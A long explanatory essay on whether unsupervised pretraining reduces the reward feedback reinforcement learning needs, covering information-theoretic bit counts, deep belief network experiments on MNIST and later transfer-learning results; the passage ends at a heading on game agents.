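# Whether Unsupervised Pretraining Reduces the Reward Feedback That Reinforcement Learning Needs

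## The claim, and how reward feedback is counted

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and changing its behaviour so that it scores better. Unsupervised pretraining trains a neural network to predict parts of unlabelled data, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a video, before the network is trained on a task. It is also called self-supervised pretraining, because the correct answers come from the data. A long-standing claim is that a network that already predicts its domain well should need far less reward feedback to learn good behaviour there.

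By 2026, debates about language models included a specific version of the claim. It holds that most of the effort in a complicated domain goes into learning the relevant concepts, and that shaping behaviour takes much less effort once a network has them. On this view, today's language models are reinforcement learners that began as text predictors, and that start made the reinforcement learning practical. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a similar division of labour for character, in which a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant.

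"Far less reward" is ambiguous, though. It could mean fewer hours of human judging, fewer attempts, less information in the scores or a smaller electricity bill, and reducing one does not necessarily reduce the others.

### From random guessing to a base model

A network might be trained to write a short program that sorts a list of names. It writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. Given the request and the program so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. This rule for choosing tokens is called its policy. An episode is one complete attempt, from the request to the last token of the program. An automatic test then runs the program and returns a reward of 1 if the list comes out sorted and 0 if it does not. The usual methods for language models, called policy gradients, raise the probability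 of the tokens in successful attempts and lower the probability of those in failed ones before the network tries again.

This procedure fails if the network starts from random weights. Suppose that only one program of ten tokens would pass the test. A network that picks tokens at random would write it about once in 10^47 attempts. This literature uses "rich domains" for domains like this one, with high-dimensional observations, many possible actions and long tasks. Random behaviour in them almost never earns reward, and the training procedure can't learn from a reward that is always zero.

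Pretraining changes the starting point for reward training. The network predicts the next token at every position in a large body of text, some of it computer code. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights, without a test or a judge. The result is a base model. Any further training on a particular task is fine-tuning, whether it uses rewards or worked examples, and fine-tuning on worked examples is called supervised fine-tuning. If the base model writes a passing program once in a hundred attempts, reward training has some successes to reinforce.

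### Four ways of counting

The reward burden is the amount of feedback a learner needs to reach a given performance, and it can be measured in at least four units. A human judgement is a person's verdict, such as when a programmer reads some code and marks it good or bad. A rewarded episode is an attempt that receives a score, even if that score is zero. Bits measure the information in those scores. Computation is the arithmetic the hardware performs to generate the attempts and update the weights.

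If the sorting task takes 100,000 scored attempts and a programmer needs a minute to judge each, she will spend almost 1,700 hours judging. Suppose instead that she judges only 5,000 attempts, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict her verdicts and scores all 100,000. Her work falls by 95 percent, but the number of rewarded episodes stays the same, and computation increases because the reward model has to run on every attempt. Everything the reward model learned about this programmer's preferences came from her 5,000 verdicts.

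Other changes to the training shift the burden in other directions.

| Change | Human judgements | Rewarded episodes | Bits per episode | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic test replaces the human judge | Almost none | Same | Same | Slightly more |
| A score from 0 to 10 replaces pass or fail | Perhaps fewer, but each takes longer | Perhaps fewer | At most about 3.5 instead of 1 | Falls if episodes fall |
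| Each episode becomes twice as long | Same number, but longer to read | Same | Same | Roughly double |
| The network is a base model instead of a random one | Fewer, if people do the scoring | Fewer, if the claim is right | More, where the success rate moves towards one half | A large cost in advance, less afterwards |

The last row contains the claim and shows why reducing the number of episodes may not reduce the total resources used. Pretraining can use more computation than it saves on any single task. It is worthwhile when many tasks share one base model, or when human attention or real-world attempts (a robot's falls, say) are scarce and processor time is comparatively plentiful.

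### What a pass or a fail can carry

Information theory sets a ceiling on how much a learner can find out from a score. An outcome that had probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits, so that a rare outcome carries much and an expected one almost nothing. Averaged over success, with probability p, and failure, with probability 1 − p, a pass/fail reward carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per episode.

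When the success probability p is 0.5, the average is exactly 1 bit per attempt. At p = 0.01, a success carries 6.6 bits but occurs only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure carries about 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08. At p = 0.001, the average is about 0.011. A thousand attempts therefore provide at most 1,000 bits at p = 0.5, about 81 at p = 0.01, and about 11 at p = 0.001. The formula is symmetrical, so a learner that succeeds 99 percent of the time also gets an average of only 0.08 bits per attempt.

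By comparison, every token in an ordinary 1,000-token text produces a prediction error. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much information these errors provide. A network that knows nothing can gain at most about 16 bits per token, the amount needed to single out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Once it knows how common each token is, about 11 bits remain. For most of pretraining, when context makes the next token fairly predictable, Ord puts the figure at about 3. The text therefore provides up to 16,000 bits to a new network and about 3,000 to a well-trained one. A program of the same length with a pass/fail test provides at most 1 bit, or 0.08 if the network passes once in a hundred attempts. At that pass rate, the well-trained network gets about 37,000 times as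 much information from the text as from the program.

Longer tasks widen the gap. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a plausible length for the reasoning that models of 2024 and 2025 produced before they got their reward, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guessed a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. Reinforcement learning also uses the hardware less efficiently, because a network can process a given text in one go but has to generate its own attempt token by token.

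These ceilings might have little to do with what networks actually learn. The best check on that is *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments that the AI company Thinking Machines published in 2025. LoRA fine-tunes a network by leaving its original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, whose size depends on a number called the rank. The company fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a base model with eight billion weights, on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If every attempt yields one bit, the whole run supplied about 320,000 bits. At Ord's rate of 3 bits per token, predicting about 107,000 tokens of text, roughly one novel, would supply as many.

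For this model, an add-on of rank 1, the smallest possible, has about 3 million parameters. Reward training with it reached the same peak accuracy as training all eight billion weights. In supervised fine-tuning, small add-ons kept up at first but fell behind as training went on, apparently because they had run out of capacity. This difference is what we would expect if rewards provide little information and texts provide a lot. But the test is loose, because 3 million parameters can hold far more than 320,000 bits, and the result would look the same if the run had taught the network several times as much.

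One bit per attempt is also an overestimate. The Thinking Machines procedure scored each attempt by how far its reward was above or below the average for the 32 attempts at the same problem. If all 32 fail, every reward equals the average and the group produces no update. This happens to about 72 percent of groups when the success rate is 0.01, and to about 97 percent when it is 0.001.

For a larger run, the same company gives a figure of 5.3 million episodes. That run produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly on a base model. The episodes supplied at most 5.3 million bits of reward feedback, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. By comparison, leading models pretrain on tens of trillions of tokens.

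### The cake and the cherries

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, described this disproportion with a popular analogy long before anyone trained language models to reason. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he said at the machine learning conference NIPS in 2016, "If intelligence is a cake, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning". He called supervised learning, which uses examples labelled by people, the icing, and reinforcement learning the cherry. In 2019 he changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised".

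He argued that the number of samples a large network needs depends on how much information it has to predict during training. In reinforcement learning it predicts one value, and in supervised learning it predicts a label. Predicting the missing part of a video involves millions of bits per sample, so it can train a much larger network.

Researchers at DeepMind answered with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley used the picture in a 2017 talk and backed it with a method, Hindsight Experience Replay, which treats whatever an attempt achieved as though it had been the goal. If the network should have sorted a list but reversed it instead, the attempt counts as a success at reversing lists. The learner can then learn from failures and needs fewer episodes, without any pretraining. This is a fair reply to part of LeCun's case, because the figure of one bit per episode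 applies to a particular reward, and a designer can often find a more informative one.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Ord noted that scoring partial success with a 32-bit number would raise the theoretical ceiling to 32 bits per episode, but he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Even 32 bits would be a small fraction of what a 1,000-token text offers.

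### Whether bits are the right thing to count

One objection to the bit count is that calling a "pass" one bit seems to leave out nearly all of what it changes. In policy gradient methods, the reward is a single number, but it multiplies a separate adjustment for each token in the episode, so one "pass" changes the network's behaviour in a thousand places.

The observation is correct, but it doesn't change the count. The network could have computed all of those adjustments before the test ran, because they follow from its own weights and its own attempt. The test result adds only one bit, which determines whether to apply them forwards or backwards.

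A better version of the objection concerns how much a learner can do with the bit of information in a reward. Some theorists distinguish the information in a signal from V-information, the part that a learner with limited computing power can extract. A signal that carries little information need not carry equally little V-information. For example, if a network already has an internal feature for "compare two neighbours and swap them if they are in the wrong order", a pass can strengthen the whole procedure at once, whereas in a random network it would strengthen many unrelated features that happened to contribute to the result. If real networks learn this way, the objection supports the claim about pretraining, because the value of each reward depends on the concepts the network already has. The example is hypothetical, however, and is not evidence about real networks.

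The other objection is that a count of raw bits doesn't measure how useful they are. Ord conceded that success or failure always matters to the task, while much of the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of very little value. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay written in reply to such estimates, relies mainly on this point to explain why reward training can transform a language model's performance at a task within a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and can bring strong gains in as few as ten. It argues that pretraining provides many bits about predicting the next token, which few people care about in itself, and that most of these bits are noise as far as the task is concerned, whereas a reward provides very few bits but all of them concern what people want.

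The essay presents the account as speculation, and one of its arguments does not work. It notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts does worse than policy gradients, even though this supervised method gets a prediction error at every token. But the model wrote those attempts itself, so the only new information in them is that they succeeded, which is the same pass/fail bit that policy gradients use. On a single problem, the first step of such fine-tuning is on average the same, up to its size, as a policy-gradient step with rewards of 1 and 0. The comparison therefore cannot show that bits from other people's text are mostly noise; whether they are depends on the text and the task.

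*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* explains that reward can solve a task when the behaviour that earns it is only a few bits away from what the base model already does, but cannot teach a language from nothing. If a network already knows 1,024 equally likely ways to write a program, picking out one of them takes 10 bits. Specifying a programming language, the habits of its users and the meaning of the word "sort" takes far more, and learning all of that from reward would be impractical at a hundredth of a bit per attempt.

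Ord hypothesized that the same scarcity of bits would have a different effect, limiting the breadth of what models learn. Rewards would be enough to teach a narrow skill in great depth, but models would improve less on tasks their makers hadn't chosen. If he is right, a small reward requirement on one benchmark is weak evidence of how much reward a generally capable system would need.

### When only some episodes have a score

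The discussion so far assumes that the agent sees its reward in every episode. In 2016, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, dropped that assumption in a problem he called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only some episodes, either a random subset or those in which it requests the reward. It still aims to do well in all of them.

An ordinary learning method can discard the unscored episodes, but it will then learn very slowly. The question is how much a better method can learn from them. In the sorting example, suppose the programmer scores one attempt in a hundred. Ten thousand attempts then yield 100 scores, and at most 100 bits of reward, but also ten thousand programs and their outputs. A network that learns to predict a program's output from its text may need few scores to learn which outputs the programmer wants.

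Christiano's setting aims to reduce only one of the four measures, the number of scores. It does not necessarily reduce attempts or computation, since the agent still has to go through the unscored episodes. The number of scores matters most to anyone who worries about supervising capable systems, because human judgement is slow and does not get cheaper as hardware improves.

### Where the unlabelled data come from

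The ten thousand unscored programs are an example of an agent's own unrewarded experience. Such data fit the agent well because they show the results of its own actions, but their usefulness depends on how well it behaves. A network that writes gibberish will collect syntax errors and learn to predict them.

Recorded observations do not have this weakness. A file of what various programs printed on various machines shows how the domain behaves, including parts that the agent would never have reached alone. For a robot, video of a kitchen that nobody is using would similarly show that water runs downhill and cupboard doors swing on their hinges. Such recordings contain nothing for the learner to imitate, so if training on them reduces the number of rewarded episodes needed, the likely reason is that the network has learned useful features of its world.

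Nearly everything that language models read is a record of human behaviour. Code that people wrote teaches a network what a list is and what sorting means, but it also contains many examples of people sorting lists. The network writes a program by the same operation it uses to predict one, so a good predictor of human code is already a policy for writing code before it receives any reward. If pretraining raises its success rate from nearly zero to one in a hundred, the reason may be that it acquired concepts or that it learned to copy.

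Current practice relies on models copying examples. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, ordinary internet text contains too few examples of a system carrying out long tasks on its own, so developers add a stage of "mid-training". In this stage, the model predicts text that resembles the behaviour they want until it succeeds often enough for reward training to begin. When a model fails to explore a useful course of action, developers look for better data that already contain it. This reduces the number of rewarded episodes needed, but the reduction comes at least partly from demonstrations and should not all be credited to concepts.

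Experimenters can partly separate the two. They can pretrain a network on observations that contain no one's choices, or they can keep the features a network learned from human data, discard its behaviour, and train a new policy from scratch on those features. If learning then takes less reward feedback in either case, that is better evidence for the claim than the success of a chatbot. Video of a skilled player at a game falls between the categories because it leaves out which keys the player pressed but clearly shows what is worth doing.

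## Deep belief networks: what early pretraining did for optimisation

Handwritten digits make a fairly clean test of whether pretraining teaches concepts or only supplies behaviour to copy, because a picture of a 7 does not show anyone classifying it. Between 2006 and 2010, researchers in Toronto and Montreal pretrained networks on such pictures and then trained them to name the digits. The feedback was a label, which is more informative than a reward because it gives the right answer whatever the network guessed. These experiments therefore provide direct evidence on whether unlabelled data can replace feedback, but only indirect evidence about reward.

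### Why deep networks were hard to train

A deep network passes its input through several hidden layers, each of which computes features from the output of the layer below. Gradient descent trains the network by shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples. A deep network can need far fewer weights than a shallow one. *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of checking whether an odd or even number of d inputs are switched on, which takes on the order of d² weights with one hidden layer but only on the order of d with about log₂ d layers. In practice, though, deep networks that started from random weights usually did no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often did worse.

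*Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) traces the difficulty of training deep networks to the dependence between layers. The lower layers have to produce features that will suit the upper layers at the end of training, while the upper layers have to use features that are still changing. Training the upper layers is easy once the lower ones are finished, but training both together is harder because the gradient measures only how the error would change if each weight moved while the others kept their current values. Low training error can hide the problem, since the top two layers of a wide network can fit the training images even when the layers below scramble the input.

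Many networks of the time used the logistic sigmoid, which made training even harder. This function maps any input into the range from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. A unit on a flat part passes almost no gradient back to the layers below. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, found the logistic sigmoid unsuited to deep networks with random starting weights.

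We can picture the training error as a landscape over all possible settings of the weights. Gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which it reaches the same minimum. If the landscape has many basins, the finished network depends on where training began.

### One layer at a time

In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) pretrained a deep network one layer at a time. They built it from restricted Boltzmann machines, each with a layer of visible units x (the pixels, in the first machine) and a layer of hidden units h. Connections run between the two layers but not within them. Hidden unit i switches on with probability sigmoid(cᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ). The same weights W are used in the other direction, where visible unit j switches on with probability sigmoid(bⱼ + Σᵢ Wᵢⱼhᵢ).

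1. Set the pixels to a training image and draw the states of the hidden units. Reconstruct the pixels from those states, then compute the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
2. Raise each weight in proportion to how often its two units are on together for the real image, and lower it in proportion to how often they are on together for the reconstruction. This rule is called contrastive divergence. Repeat it over the whole training set, 30 times in the original experiment.
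3. Freeze the weights. Run every image through the layer and treat the hidden activity as the data for a second machine, which learns in the same way. Then add a third.
4. Adjust all the layers together.

The stack is a deep belief network, and the procedure is greedy because each layer learns without regard to later layers. Hinton and his co-authors proved that adding a layer never reduces a lower bound on the probability the model gives the data. The proof assumes layers of equal size and a slower learning rule, and the guarantee does not hold under contrastive divergence.

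The network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units. It was trained and tested on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. After the greedy stage, which took a few hours per layer, it misclassified 2.49 percent of the test images. After joint adjustment, which brought the total training time to about a week, it misclassified 1.25 percent. The error rate was about 1.5 percent for the best ordinary networks that used no knowledge of image geometry, and 1.4 percent for a support vector machine, the strongest rival method. The pretraining was not entirely unsupervised, because the top layer received the digit labels as part of its input.

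Hinton and colleagues also argued that an image constrains the weights by many more bits than its label does, ten years before LeCun made the same argument with his cake analogy. A label that picks one digit out of ten carries about 3.3 bits, so 60,000 labels carry at most about 200,000 bits, while the network has about 1.7 million weights. The same number of black-and-white images of this size could carry up to 47 million bits, but real digits carry much less because they are predictable.

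Bengio's group in Montreal then simplified the method and added controls. In one version, each layer was an auto-encoder, which learns to reproduce its input from its own hidden units. In another, each layer learned from labels, still one layer at a time. All the networks finished with ordinary training on the labels. These were the error rates on the MNIST test images:

| Starting point | Test error |
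|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, deep belief network | 1.2% |
| Three hidden layers, auto-encoders | 1.4% |
| Three hidden layers, each pretrained with labels | 2.0% |
| Three hidden layers, random weights | 2.4% |
| One hidden layer, random weights | 1.9% |

Training one layer at a time reduced error by 0.4 percentage points when the layers were trained on labels, and by 1.0 to 1.2 when they were trained to model the images. Most of the benefit therefore came from the unsupervised objective. Bengio and colleagues suggested that a layer trained on labels discards information that it cannot use but later layers could have combined into something useful.

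### Four hundred random starts

Earlier comparisons had used one or a few random starts, so luck could have accounted for some of the difference. Erhan's group, also in Montreal, chose the best settings for each kind of network using ten starts, then trained with up to 400 more. They compared deep belief networks, stacks of denoising auto-encoders and ordinary networks, each with one to five hidden layers. A denoising auto-encoder receives an image with some of its pixels blanked out and learns to restore the original. Besides MNIST, they used small synthetic images of triangles and squares, and InfiniteMNIST, which produces a practically endless supply of digits by stretching and bending the originals.

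On MNIST, pretraining took 50 passes through the images for each layer, and labelled training took 50 passes. Both stages used the same images, so the pretrained networks had no extra data. With one hidden layer, the average test error was 1.41 percent with pretraining and 1.81 percent without, a difference of about 40 mistakes in 10,000 images. With two layers, the figures were 1.37 and 1.77 percent. These differences were much larger than the variation between starts, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.10 points.

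The gap between networks with and without pretraining grew with depth. With pretraining, the error fell steadily from one hidden layer to four, and the spread between starts stayed about the same. Without it, the error rose after two layers, the spread grew sharply, and the researchers could not train five-layer networks at all. Even with pretraining, five layers did worse than four.

The study also plotted how 50 pretrained and 50 randomly initialised networks changed during training, comparing them by their outputs on the test images. The two groups began in different regions of the plot and stayed apart. Within each group, the networks moved together for about seven passes through the data and then separated, apparently into different minima. The pretrained group occupied a much smaller region.

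### Weight scale, optimisation or regularisation

There were three possible explanations for why pretraining helped. It might simply leave the weights at a better scale. It might help gradient descent reach a lower training error, which is the optimisation explanation. Or it might act as a regulariser, which restricts how freely a network fits its training data and so improves its performance on new data.

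To test whether pretraining helps mainly by setting the scale of the weights, Erhan and colleagues pretrained a network, recorded the distribution of weights in each layer, and drew new weights independently from those distributions. The new networks had weights of the right sizes but none of the relationships between them. Their error was 1.94 percent with one layer and 1.69 percent with two. These results were close to those from ordinary random weights and far from those from pretraining, so scale could not be the main reason pretraining helped.

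An experiment supported the optimisation explanation. In Bengio's 2007 study, nearly every network fitted the MNIST training set perfectly, which made it hard to tell whether pretraining helped with fitting. The researchers reduced the top hidden layer to 20 units, too few to make up for poor features in the layers below. Training error was then 0.59 percent without pretraining and zero with it. But the researchers had stopped training when error on a separate validation set stopped improving. When Erhan's group repeated the test and let training continue, the pretrained networks had higher training error than the others but still did better on new images.

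Other results pointed the same way:

- At the same training cost, pretrained networks consistently had a lower test cost than randomly started ones.
- When the researchers pretrained one, two or all three layers of a network, each additional layer improved the test results and worsened the final training error.
- Pretraining helped networks with large layers but harmed those with small ones, in tests that ranged from 25 to 800 units per layer. This is what a regulariser would do, because a small network has little freedom to spare.

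Ordinary regularisation, which penalises large weights, helped much less than pretraining. With a single hidden layer, pretraining also lowered the training cost, which did not fit the regularisation account. The researchers tentatively suggested that deeper pretrained stacks may lose some information about the label as the input passes up through the layers.

The experiment with unlimited data complicated the account further. A normal regulariser becomes useless as data accumulate, because the data prevent the network from fitting chance patterns. On InfiniteMNIST, the best weight penalty was zero, but the benefit of pretraining persisted through millions of examples and, if anything, grew. The pretrained networks had 2.5 million unsupervised updates followed by 7.5 million with labels, while the others had 10 million with labels. Pretraining therefore gave lower error with a quarter fewer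 labels. This is the closest the study comes to measuring a saving in feedback, although it used only one random start for each kind of network.

A pretrained network with one hidden layer also had lower error on the 10 million examples it had been trained on, which looks like an optimisation effect. Erhan and colleagues reconciled the findings with an explanation based on the order of training. Weights tend to grow during training, and as they grow the network becomes less linear and gradient descent can no longer move easily from one basin to another. Early examples should therefore matter more than later ones. To test this, they divided a run of 10 million examples into ten parts, replaced one part at a time with fresh draws, and measured how much the finished network's outputs varied. Early parts had more influence than those in the middle, though the last examples also had a large influence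 because the learning rate never fell. Pretraining reduced the variation. Even with endless data, then, a network can stay in whatever basin its first examples happened to lead it to, and pretraining starts it in a better one.

### From r_k to π_k

The study also wrote this idea down as a formula. Divide the permitted settings of the weights θ into basins R₁, R₂ and so on, where basin R_k has volume v_k. Let r_k be the probability that a random start falls in basin R_k, and let π_k be the probability that pretraining ends there. Pretraining then amounts to a prior distribution over the weights,

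P(θ) = π_k / v_k for any θ in basin R_k,

and random initialisation has the same form with r_k in place of π_k. The regularisation term is −log P(θ), which is large in a basin that pretraining rarely reaches. Inside any one basin the term is constant and has no slope, so it never pulls on the weights during later training. All of its effect comes through the starting point.

Suppose that some basins lead to networks with 1.4 percent error and the rest to networks with 1.8 percent. If a random start lands in one of the better basins 5 percent of the time, the average error is 1.78 percent. If pretraining raises that probability to 95 percent, the average falls to 1.42 percent, although neither the landscape nor the labelled training has changed. The real shift may be more extreme, because none of the 50 randomly started networks in the plots came near the pretrained ones. Nobody can calculate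 r_k, π_k or v_k for a real network, and the researchers presented the formula only as an illustration.

### Better minima, and whether concepts explain them

Pretraining finds better optima, as a popular summary holds, if "better" means better on new data. The summary's explanation is that the network already represents the key concepts. On ordinary MNIST, however, deep pretrained networks usually ended with higher training error, so they were worse solutions to the problem that gradient descent was solving. Pretraining did reduce both training and test error in networks with one hidden layer, and also with unlimited data, where the two errors converge.

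Pictures of the learned features give the second half some support. In a pretrained deep belief network, units in the first layer responded to pen strokes, units in the second to parts of digits and units in the third to whole digits. After 7.5 million updates with labels, the features looked much the same, and the first layer had changed least. In networks without pretraining, the features in the second and third layers were harder to interpret. A detector for part of a digit can reasonably be called a concept, and the pretrained networks had learned such detectors before labelled training began.

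But a feature that explains the images does not necessarily help with the task. According to Erhan's paper, pretraining helps only to the extent that learning P(X), the distribution of the inputs, helps with learning P(Y|X), the probability of each label given an input. This would explain the harm to small networks. A layer with few units can represent only the largest variations among the images, perhaps slant or thickness, which may be of little use for identifying the digit. A wide layer has room for the useful features as well.

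For digits the two distributions are closely related, because images of the same digit cluster together. Bengio's 2007 study included a task where they are not. The networks had to predict the next month's return on a cotton futures contract from 13 averages of past returns. A deep network with random weights had a test error of 43.0 percent. Unsupervised pretraining with units designed for black-and-white pixels raised the error to 45.0 percent, the same as logistic regression. Pretraining with units suited to continuous numbers lowered it to 35.8 percent. The error fell further, to 31.4 percent, when the labels also helped to train the first layer, so that feedback shaped the network's concepts as well as their use.

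Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, turned this dependence into an exact condition for a simpler kind of network. A linear network only multiplies and adds, so extra layers do not let it represent anything new, but they do change how it learns. Saxe and his co-authors broke the task into independent associations between a pattern in the input and a pattern in the output. If an association has strength s in the data and the network currently represents it with strength u, then in a network with one hidden layer u changes according to

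τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Growth is slow when u is small, because the current strength multiplies the remaining error. For s = 1, moving from u = 0.001 to 0.99 takes about 5.8τ. Starting from 0.9, it takes 1.2τ. In deeper networks the delay from a weak start is greater still.

An auto-encoder trained on the inputs alone strengthens the directions in which the inputs vary, known as their principal components. This gives labelled training large starting values of u, but only if those directions match the input patterns that predict the labels. MNIST approximately meets this condition, and a pretrained linear network learned MNIST faster than one with small random weights, even counting pretraining time.

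Another result in the same study weakens the explanation based on concepts. Linear networks whose layers started as random orthogonal matrices, which change a signal's direction without stretching or shrinking it, learned MNIST as fast as pretrained ones. The two curves were indistinguishable at every depth tested, even though the random matrices contained no information about digits. At least in linear networks, the gain in speed therefore came from weights that carry signals through many layers without stretching or shrinking them much, and knowledge of the domain was only one way to get such weights.

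This also shows a limit of Erhan's test of weight scale. Drawing each weight independently destroys every relationship between the weights, including orthogonality, which can be set up without data. The test ruled out the size of the weights as the explanation, but not every explanation that doesn't depend on the images. However, Saxe and colleagues measured learning speed, and a linear network cannot show whether orthogonal weights would also have matched the lower test error of Erhan's nonlinear networks.

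### Why the method faded

Simpler ways of making deep networks easier to train later largely removed the need for pretraining, as we would expect if much of its benefit came from easier training. Researchers scaled the initial random weights so that signals kept their size from layer to layer. They replaced the sigmoid with the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its gradient does not vanish for large positive inputs. They also had larger labelled datasets and simpler regularisers, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, and data augmentation, which adds shifted or mirrored copies of the labelled images.

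*An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances* (Paine, Khorrami and colleagues, 2014) examined what pretraining still contributed. It used networks with rectified units and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The pretrained networks first learned to reconstruct all 50,000 images, then trained on labels for some or all of them. One set of tests, which also used slightly shifted copies of the images, compared accuracy with and without pretraining. The last column gives an estimate of how many labels a network without pretraining would have needed to reach the same accuracy as the pretrained one. The estimate comes from interpolating between the results without pretraining on a logarithmic scale.

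| Labels per class | Without pretraining | With pretraining | Labels per class for the same accuracy without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.0% | 55.5% | about 215 |
| 500 | 64.8% | 68.4% | about 670 |
| 1,000 | 73.3% | 74.1% | about 1,140 |
| 5,000 | 82.7% | 83.6% | beyond the tested range |

With 100 labels per class, pretraining helped about as much as doubling the labels. With 1,000, it helped about as much as adding 14 percent more labels. These rough estimates suggest that pretraining reduced the labels needed by 100 to 200 per class at each of these three sizes, so the proportional reduction was smaller when there were more labels.

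In a separate set of tests without shifted images, pretraining added 4.09 percentage points when there were 50 unlabelled images for every labelled one. Data augmentation and dropout each added less on their own, and all three together added 15.86 points. When every image had a label, pretraining reduced accuracy by 0.67 points. The shifted-image tests showed a gain of 0.9 points at the same ratio, so pretraining probably made little difference once labels were plentiful. On STL-10, which has 100,000 unlabelled images and 1,000 labelled ones in each training run, pretraining added 3.87 points, but only 1.69 when the researchers also varied the colours of the labelled images.

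These results are hard to reconcile with the lasting benefit on InfiniteMNIST. However, the experiments used different kinds of networks as well as different data, and Erhan's networks had sigmoid units, which made training very sensitive to the initial weights. Rectified units and better random initialisation probably removed most of that sensitivity. Unlabelled data still helped when labels were scarce, as statisticians would expect.

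### The return, first in language

The ratio of unlabelled to labelled data is much higher for text than for CIFAR-10. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le's *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015) pretrained a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, either to predict the next word or to reproduce a passage. It then trained the network to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Pretraining reduced the network's error from 13.5 percent to between 7 and 8 percent.

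Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder measured how many labels pretraining saved in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018). They pretrained a network on Wikipedia and then on unlabelled texts of the same type as those in the task. On one dataset, the pretrained network needed only 100 labelled examples to match a network trained from scratch on about 100 times as many. On CIFAR-10, the comparable factor had been about two. Later that year, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same training sequence to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Without pretraining, the transformer's average score over a set of language tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9.

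By 2018, the standard practice for images was to pretrain with labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by subject. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) instead trained networks from random weights to find and outline objects in COCO, a set of more than 100,000 photographs. Given enough extra training steps, these networks did as well as pretrained ones, even with only a tenth of the COCO images. ImageNet pretraining therefore saved computation on this task but had little effect on the number of labels needed. This is weaker evidence about unsupervised pretraining, because ImageNet pretraining uses labels, but it shows that faster learning does not necessarily mean fewer labels are needed.

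Behnam Neyshabur, Hanie Sedghi and Chiyuan Zhang returned to basins of attraction in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020). They fine-tuned two networks from the same pretrained weights and measured the error along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. The error stayed low, so both networks were in the same basin. Two networks trained from random weights had a barrier of higher error between them. This matches the tight cluster of pretrained networks in Erhan's plots, although the pretraining again used labels. The researchers also cut the images of the new task into blocks and shuffled them, which destroyed the shapes of the objects. Pretraining still helped somewhat, so some of its benefit came from low-level statistics of the data rather than recognisable visual features.

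Once a network is in a good basin, it may need only a simple adjustment. Armen Aghajanyan, Luke Zettlemoyer and Sonal Gupta measured how simple in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). Instead of adjusting all D weights of a network, they trained a short list z of d numbers and set the weights to

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the pretrained network and P is a fixed random projection that spreads the d numbers over all D weights. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that gives 90 percent of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, about 200 numbers were enough to judge whether two sentences mean the same. The 90 percent threshold is lenient here, because always answering "yes" is right about two-thirds of the time on that test. The trend is more informative: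 the intrinsic dimension fell as pretraining went on, and larger models tended to have lower values.

If the intrinsic dimension is low, so that a few hundred numbers can specify the change a task requires, a few thousand labels may carry enough information to find that change. The Thinking Machines experiments of 2025 fit this account, since an add-on of the smallest possible rank was enough for reward training. But neither result shows that those few directions correspond to concepts. The projection P is random, and a network could be easy to adjust for the same kind of reason that orthogonal weights made linear networks quick to train.

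More pretraining can make a model harder to adjust. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion weights, from different stages of its pretraining. After the same kind of instruction training, the version that had read 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 percent lower on several standard tests than the version that had read 2.3 trillion. The researchers attributed the loss to the weights becoming more sensitive, so that a change of a given size did more damage to what the network had already learned.

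## Game agents that predict while they learn from reward

The networks in the previous section learned from labels, whereas a game agent learns from a score that may stay at zero for thousands of steps. The agent also receives a new observation at every step, so it can make predictions and check them whether or not it has scored. Several research groups have trained a single network on both these predictions and the reward.

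### A cart, a pole and a moon lander

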